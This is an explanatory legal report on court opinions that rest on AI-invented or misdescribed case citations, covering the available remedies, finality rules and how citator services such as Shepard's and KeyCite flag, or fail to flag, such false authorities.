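Suppose that a U.S. court of appeals rules for a tenant, holding in a published opinion that tenants have three years to sue under a federal housing law. The judges rely on the words of the statute, two real decisions and one invented case that an AI tool gave to a law clerk. The result is right, and any court that read the statute would reach it. The table applies each approach to the tenant's victory and to the opinion.

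| Approach | The tenant's victory | The published opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Nullity (*Pooja Ramesh Singh*) | Set aside | Falls too |
| Decide the merits (Andhra Pradesh High Court) | Stands | Stands, perhaps with a caution from a higher court |
| Forfeiture (*Torres Campos*) | Stands if the landlord objected too late | Stands with the invented case in it |
| Confidence in the outcome (*H. C. v. Contreras*) | Stands | Stands with the invented case in it |
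| Automatic reversal (Mixon) | Reversed, if a higher court hears the case | Falls too |
| Vacate and reassign (*Fitch*) | Vacated, and other judges decide again | Falls too |
| *Per incuriam* | Stands | Still binding, because the judges overlooked nothing |

Nullity, automatic reversal and reassignment all force the tenant to argue again for a result that will not change, and lower courts lose a correct rule in the meantime. Automatic reversal would also be rare, because the Supreme Court seldom takes a case just to correct an error. The other approaches leave an invented case in a binding opinion, where later judges can copy it.

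Neither outcome is necessary, because judges can correct an opinion without changing the judgment. The panel could delete the invented case, announce the deletion and leave the tenant's victory in place. The landlord can ask for a rehearing, normally within 14 days, or 45 if the federal government is a party, but has little reason to seek a correction that would not change the result, so someone else would have to point out the error. The U.S. Supreme Court asks readers of its newly issued opinions to report typographical and other formal errors, and courts of appeals could invite reports of false citations in the same way.

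Deletion is enough only if the remaining reasons still support the result. If the statute gave no time limit and the judges had taken the three years from the invented case, deleting that case would leave the limit without a legal basis. They should then withdraw the opinion and hear the parties again, even if three years is a sensible limit. For a misdescribed authority, the judges would replace the false description with an accurate one and check whether the conclusion still follows. The result is harsher for *Torres Campos*, where the order cited only the two false cases.

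### When the deadline has passed

All of these approaches except correction by the court itself depend on somebody noticing the false authority in time. The loser of a federal civil case generally has 30 days to appeal, or 60 if the federal government is a party. After that, Rule 60(b) lets a judge reopen a final judgment for a few reasons, including "mistake". In *Kemp v. United States* (2022), the Supreme Court held that "mistake" includes a judge's own legal errors. A motion on that ground must be filed within a year at most, and some courts allow much less time if the loser could have appealed.

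The one-year limit does not apply to void judgments. But in *United Student Aid Funds v. Espinosa* (2010), the Supreme Court limited void judgments to those with rare defects, such as a serious lack of jurisdiction or a failure to notify a party, and held that a judgment is not void merely because it is wrong. Adopting the Indian nullity rule would therefore require a change in American law. A claim of fraud on the court has no fixed deadline either, but it generally requires deliberate deception, and a lawyer who trusted a chatbot did not intend to deceive. In an ordinary civil case, a litigant who discovers 18 months after an unappealed ruling that it relied on an invented case probably has no remedy. Prisoners have other ways to challenge a conviction, with their own deadlines.

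The Supreme Court has treated judgments as final even when the loser was plainly right about the law. In *Federated Department Stores v. Moitie* (1981), several groups of shoppers lost similar lawsuits on the same ground. Most appealed, and the appeals court revived their cases. Two plaintiffs did not appeal, and the Supreme Court refused to let them sue again.

Courts protect final judgments because people act on them by selling houses, settling debts and remarrying. But self-represented litigants are the least likely to discover within 30 days that a Westlaw number is false. Rulemakers could start the one-year period for a fabricated authority on the day the losing party could reasonably have discovered the fabrication, though some judgments would then stay open for longer.

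Later decisions in other lawsuits are harder to undo. A vacated opinion no longer binds anyone, but a judgment that relied on it as precedent remains in force. Rule 60(b) allows relief from a judgment "based on" an earlier one that a court has since reversed, but federal courts generally apply this only when the earlier judgment settled the parties' own rights, not when it served as precedent. The loser in the later lawsuit therefore has to appeal in time.

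The Indian judges set aside both the first ruling and the appeal tribunal's, but the two belonged to the same lawsuit. Their rule covers fake material with an "indirect bearing" on a decision. Read literally, that might include a decision in another company's case that cited the tribunal's order but contained nothing false itself. A court that accepted this reading would then have to decide whether the rule also covers cases that cited that decision, and the judgment sets no limit.

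Pending lawsuits are easier to protect because a letter is enough, like the one Outlook Therapeutics' lawyers sent about the CorMedix opinion. Those lawyers had to find the problem themselves. A court that withdraws a decision could instead search for the rulings and filings that have cited it and write to the judges concerned. For an ordinary trial ruling, there would be few judges to write to, and often none.

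## What citator services catch and what they miss

Citators track how later courts treat real decisions, so they help catch citations to decisions that a higher court has overturned. They are much less useful against invented decisions and misdescriptions of real ones. A citator's coloured mark appears beside nearly every decision on Lexis and many on Westlaw. Law schools teach students to check this mark before citing a decision, and according to Jotwell, some teachers warn that skipping this step could be malpractice.

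### From a new opinion to a coloured flag

*Yellow Flag Fever* (Kirschenfeld, 2016) traces the idea of a citator to the early nineteenth century, when the American judge Joseph Story thought of adding letters to a table of cases, such as D for doubted and O for overruled. Shepard's, now part of Lexis, has covered American law since 1873. Westlaw introduced KeyCite in the 1990s, and Bloomberg Law has a third service, BCite.

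All three services work in roughly the same way. When a court issues an opinion, software finds the citations in it and links each one to the decision it refers to. Editors, with some help from software, determine how the new opinion treats each older decision and choose a label, such as "followed", "distinguished" or "overruled". The label and a matching signal appear on the older decision's page, with a link to the new opinion. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) reports that all three services employ teams of legal editors, though outsiders can't see how the companies divide the work between people and programs.

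| What happened to the decision | Shepard's | KeyCite |
|---|---|---|
| A later court followed or affirmed it | Green | No flag |
| A later court distinguished or criticised it | Yellow | Yellow |
| A court reversed or overruled it | Red | Red, with stripes if only part of it fell |
| It relied on a case that a court has since overruled | Orange "At Risk" | Orange "Overruling Risk" |

The main signals depend on what later courts write. A new opinion normally starts without a warning, however bad its own citations are.

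The two big citator services, Shepard's and KeyCite, mark very different numbers of decisions. LexisNexis' *Shepard's Signal™ vs. Westlaw® KeyCite®* (2026) compared the first 1,000 decisions that appeared in both databases in a search for "admissibility of evidence." KeyCite left 77.3% of them without a flag, while Shepard's left only 1.3% without a signal. Each service marked about 2.5% red, though not necessarily the same decisions. The study did not check whether the signals were right.

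### Looking up a case that does not exist

According to a court order in *Mata*, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the citation given for *Varghese*, 925 F.3d 1339, falls within *A.D. v. Azar*, a real decision of another appeals court that begins on page 1291. Any signal a reader finds by entering that citation is therefore about *Azar*, but a reader who checks only the colour could take it as approval of *Varghese*. Searching by name may turn up nothing, or it may lead to *Varghese v. China Shenghuo Pharmaceutical Holdings*, an unrelated New York case from 2008.

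A missing flag is no warning either, since most of the decisions in the LexisNexis comparison had no KeyCite flag. Paxton's *Citations and AI Citator*, a help page for an AI citator, states that a missing badge does not mean the company has confirmed the case as good law. Kirschenfeld argues that no citator can show that a case is good law, because it can only list what later courts have written about the case, which may be nothing.

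### How often the signals are right

In 2018, Paul Hellyer, a librarian at William & Mary Law School, published what he believed was the largest statistical comparison of citators. Filevine's *Open Letter to Users of Westlaw and LexisNexis* (2026), written by the head of a company that sells a rival citator, describes his method and quotes him at length. Hellyer started with 73 decisions published in January 1984 by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He collected the 357 later citations of them that Shepard's, KeyCite or BCite had labelled negative, read the later opinions, and judged for himself how each court had treated the earlier decision.

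All three services labelled the treatment negative in only 53 of the 357, or 15%, and gave it the same kind of negative label in 40 of those. Shepard's and KeyCite missed or mislabelled about a third of the negative treatments, and BCite more than two thirds.

Jotwell reports that the treatments the citators missed entirely were in unpublished opinions, which may matter less to lawyers. The wrong labels were more serious. The U.S. Supreme Court had overruled four cases in the sample, and each citator mislabelled at least one of them. One citator mislabelled three. Hellyer also showed how a wrong label on one case can lead to wrong labels on others.

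These error rates are probably minimums, because the sample excludes any criticism that all three services missed. The sample also comes from one court and one month, and the companies have had eight years to improve. But no independent study seems to have repeated the comparison.

Kirschenfeld had found similar disagreement two years earlier. He took 116 decisions with a yellow KeyCite flag and looked for the later case that each service treated as the most negative. Shepard's and KeyCite picked the same later case for only 31 decisions, and in 17 of those they gave different descriptions of how it had treated the earlier one. He judged that Shepard's had the right description in 11 of the 17 and KeyCite in nine, but 17 cases are too few to rank the services. In one of them, an Ohio court had listed *Brandenburger v. Thompson* among the cases behind a rule that the Supreme Court had since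 rejected. Shepard's fairly labeled this "questioned". KeyCite labeled it "disagreed with", although the Ohio court had expressed no disagreement of its own.

Several companies now sell citators built on AI. Legal Tech Monitor's *New Citators from vLex and Paxton* (2024) covers two early ones, and Filevine launched another in September 2026. Filevine claims in its letter that the older services often mislabel negative treatment, but it gives no test figures for them or for its own product.

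Demir and Canbaz used Hellyer's data to test how well four language models could classify what a later court had done with an older case. They left out citations on which experts could reasonably disagree and found 239 of the remaining 329 later opinions on CourtListener. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate with five broad categories, at 79.1%, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was the most accurate with the detailed labels, at 67.7%.

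The most important category was the 30 citations in which a court had overruled or otherwise invalidated the older case. Gemini found 21 of them and wrongly put four others in the category. The researchers also kept ten citations that a commercial citator had wrongly marked as negative, and Gemini correctly labelled only five of these as neutral. It labelled *Kail v. Heckler* as narrowed by a later court, which had only corrected one party's reading of the case.

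Newer models may do better. The paper is also unclear about how hard the test was, because it says in one place that the models received the relevant paragraphs and in another that they received the whole opinion. The difference matters because part of a citator's job is finding the relevant passage in a long opinion.

### *Varghese* in the databases

The copy of *Varghese* that Castel attached to his order was watermarked with a warning not to cite it. Westlaw and Lexis add new rulings quickly, and both loaded the attachment's text as if it were part of the ruling. According to UNC Law Library, their software also added links to the citations inside the fake opinion, and these led to other fake cases. The library's law librarian emailed contacts at the databases the next morning, and within a few days both companies had replaced the text with an image of the document and added disclaimers.

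A picture shows readers exactly what ChatGPT wrote, but a text search won't find it and software can't turn its citations into links. Those links matter because databases use them to show readers which citations are real. LexisNexis (2025) advises users to trust only citations that have a link. A false link can also add the fake opinion to the list of decisions citing a real case. For example, the link on the invented "Holliday" citation could have led to *Gibbs v. Maxwell House*.

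Castel warned in *Mata v. Avianca* that fake opinions can damage the reputation of the judges whose names appear on them. According to Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions, Incorporated*, the fake *Varghese* opinion listed Judge Patrick Higginbotham of the Fifth Circuit as a panel member. While the text was searchable, someone looking for Higginbotham's opinions could have found this fake one.

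UNC Law Library found only one later decision citing *Varghese*, which was *Fletcher*, where Elrod fined a lawyer $2,500. Neither database links the citation to anything.

Databases could also introduce errors themselves. In *Fletcher*, the lawyer, Heather Hersh, blamed her false quotations on case summaries in free databases. The judges read the summaries of her cited cases on CourtListener, Justia and FindLaw, did not find the quotations, and found her explanation unbelievable. Still, Westlaw now has a button that generates an AI summary of a case's negative treatment, according to Thomson Reuters' *Be confident your case is built on good law*, so a citator could itself produce a false description.

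### The warnings in use by June 2026

Westlaw and Lexis now put a notice at the top of decisions that discuss false authorities. Westlaw's editors describe the citations as "likely generated by AI tools used by a party or counsel" and add that they are "not attributable to the Court". They normally add the notice within a day or two of loading the decision. In its new notice, Lexis uses the phrase "unverifiable citations that may be invalid" beside a pink triangle with a red exclamation mark. Both services leave the false citation in the text and remove its link, though each has sometimes linked a false citation to the real case printed at the cited page.

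On 5 June 2026, UNC Law Library counted 889 marked decisions on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw. Charlotin's database had 1,058 American entries at about the same time, roughly 720 from federal courts and 340 from state courts.

| | Charlotin | Lexis | Westlaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal | about 720 | 673 (93%) | 645 (90%) |
| State | about 340 | 216 (64%) | 152 (45%) |

The percentages compare totals, not lists of cases. The services may have marked some decisions that Charlotin missed, so the real overlap could be lower. Still, the gap is much wider for state courts, where many people appear without a lawyer and many rulings never reach a commercial database, so the services can't put warnings on them.

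Lexis also plans to let users jump to the first suspected citation and to label each one by type of error: an invented citation, an invented name with a real case's number, a false quotation from a real case, or a false holding attributed to a real case. This would be the first citator feature to separate fabricated from misdescribed authorities, though the labels would not cover wrong pincites.

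### What gets no warning

In most decisions that carry warnings, a judge caught the error. When a judge believed a false authority, nothing in the decision's text reveals the problem. Fewer than ten of the decisions discussed in this report are known to rest on false authorities, compared with hundreds that carry a warning because a judge spotted one.

Even after someone discovers the error, Westlaw's wording can mislead. It is accurate for *Mata*, where a party's lawyer submitted the fake cases, but it would be wrong for Wingate's restraining order in Mississippi and Neals' CorMedix opinion, where the false citations came from the judges' own chambers. The Lexis notice avoids this problem by not naming anyone, but it also leaves out whether the judge relied on the citations or rejected them, which readers need to know before citing the decision.

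An appeal doesn't always produce a warning either. If a higher court vacates an order, as in *Payne*, a citator can list that as negative history. But in *Torres Campos*, the judges upheld an order that cited only two fictional cases. If Lexis had that order in its database, "affirmed" would count as positive treatment, which Shepard's marks in green.

Misdescribed authorities get past citators even more easily. An editor labels how the new court treated the older case, not whether the court read it correctly. If a judge relies on *Roe* for a rule it does not contain, the natural label is "followed", which is how the summary of *Beckwith* labeled *Santa Clara* in 1889. The mistake then improves the older case's record, and a negative signal can appear only if a later judge points out the mistake.

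### Passing a flag to later cases

Citators already extend some warnings from an overruled decision to later cases that relied on it. In 2015, the Washington Supreme Court abolished a rule that stopped employees from suing for wrongful dismissal if they had another adequate remedy. It named three cases that had developed the rule but did not mention *Weiss v. Lonnquist*, which had relied on all three. Gallagher Law Library (2018) explains how a new Westlaw feature put an orange warning on *Weiss* anyway. The feature looks for cases that rely on an overruled decision and excludes those that merely cite it.

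Thomson Reuters' *KeyCite Overruling Risk* explains that the Overruling Risk warning also appears next to the affected paragraphs, which are enclosed in orange brackets. Shepard's has a similar "At Risk" signal with a short explanation. The patent *Systems and Methods for Identifying a Risk of Impliedly Overruled Content*, by Fazly, Custis and colleagues, describes software that first extracts a "case triple" that includes an overruling case.

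All of these features must start from an invalid decision. Westlaw's covers decisions that are "otherwise invalid", so it might start from a vacated order. It would not start from an order that an appeals court upheld or from an opinion whose false authority nobody has challenged in court. It can't start from an invented case either, because no court can overrule a decision that was never made.

A citator company could extend the same method to false authorities in four steps.

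1. An editor records which passage of an opinion relies on a false authority, what point it was meant to support, and how anyone knows it is false.
2. Software lists the later opinions that cite this opinion, and also searches all opinions for the false citation itself, since a judge may have copied it without naming the source.
3. Software picks out the later opinions that rely on the affected passage, and an editor checks them.
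4. The editor puts a notice beside the paragraph that relies on it, then repeats the process for the opinions that cite that paragraph.

Most of the 889 marked decisions on Lexis shouldn't be used as starting points, because the judges rejected the false authority. *Mata* has 289 later citations in Shepard's, and a program that treated it as a tainted opinion would put warnings on rulings that cite it for good reasons. *Fletcher*, in which the court warned lawyers about *Varghese*, would also be marked.

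Software could help sort the decisions. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) tests whether a model can read an opinion, such as *Hohn v. United States*, and identify the case it overruled. A similar test could use rulings about AI errors and check whether a model can identify which citations were false and whether the judge had relied on them. An editor would still have to confirm the answers, since one wrong answer could lead to many wrong flags.

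### How many flags would be false alarms?

Suppose nine later opinions cite each opinion, about the average Fowler and colleagues found for the Supreme Court, and three of the nine rely on the affected point. The one-third share is a guess. Suppose also the software finds 80% of the opinions that rely on the point and wrongly flags 10% of the others. The first step would produce 2.4 correct flags (3 × 0.8) and 0.6 false ones (6 × 0.1), so 80% of the flags would be correct.

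| Steps from the tainted opinion | Opinions that rely on the error | Flags if every citing opinion gets one | Share right | Flags if software checks for reliance | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 33% | 3 | 80% |
| 2 | 9 | 81 | 11% | 9 | 64% |
| 3 | 27 | 729 | 4% | 27 | 51% |

The share of correct flags falls at each step because a wrong flag leads to as many new flags as a correct one, and all the flags it leads to are wrong. If a fraction q of flags are correct after one step, a fraction q^k are correct after k steps. The totals are too high because courts often cite related opinions together, so the same opinion would be counted several times. The share of correct flags would still fall without these duplicates.

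An editor who checked every flag before the software continued would keep wrong flags from producing more. Over three steps, the editor would read about 28 opinions and find 22 of the 39 that rely on the error. That is manageable for a Supreme Court opinion. Most trial orders have few or no later citations, so checking them would take almost no work.

Language models may wrongly flag more citations than this example assumes. Using only 17 to 37 examples per category, Verma found that several models rejected valid citations when the cited case appeared in a passage that distinguished or criticised a different case. Opinions about false authorities contain many such passages.

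A flag can also correctly report that one opinion relied on another and still mislead readers about the law. A later opinion may rely on a passage that cited one invented case and two real ones, and the rule may still be sound. Vanderbilt University Library similarly warns that an ordinary negative signal may concern a different issue from the one the reader cares about. An opposing lawyer could use the flag to attack a good decision, and a cautious lawyer might stop citing it. The notice should therefore state only the facts, for example that the paragraph relies on an opinion that cited a non-existent case, and list any real authorities that support the same point.

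Kirschenfeld asked what a citator adds if its flags mean only that the lawyer should read the case, which a competent lawyer will do anyway. This objection is weaker against flags for false authorities than against most other flags, because even a careful reading of a later opinion does not reveal that the case behind its source was invented. The reader would have to trace the citations back one or more steps, as Ellman and Ellman did with "frightening and high".

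The notice would have no legal force, and a lower court would still have to follow a binding opinion that carried one. But it could prompt a lawyer to ask the higher court to correct the opinion. If the court deleted the invented case and confirmed that its other reasons were enough to support its decision, an editor could update the original record and clear the warnings that depended on that record.
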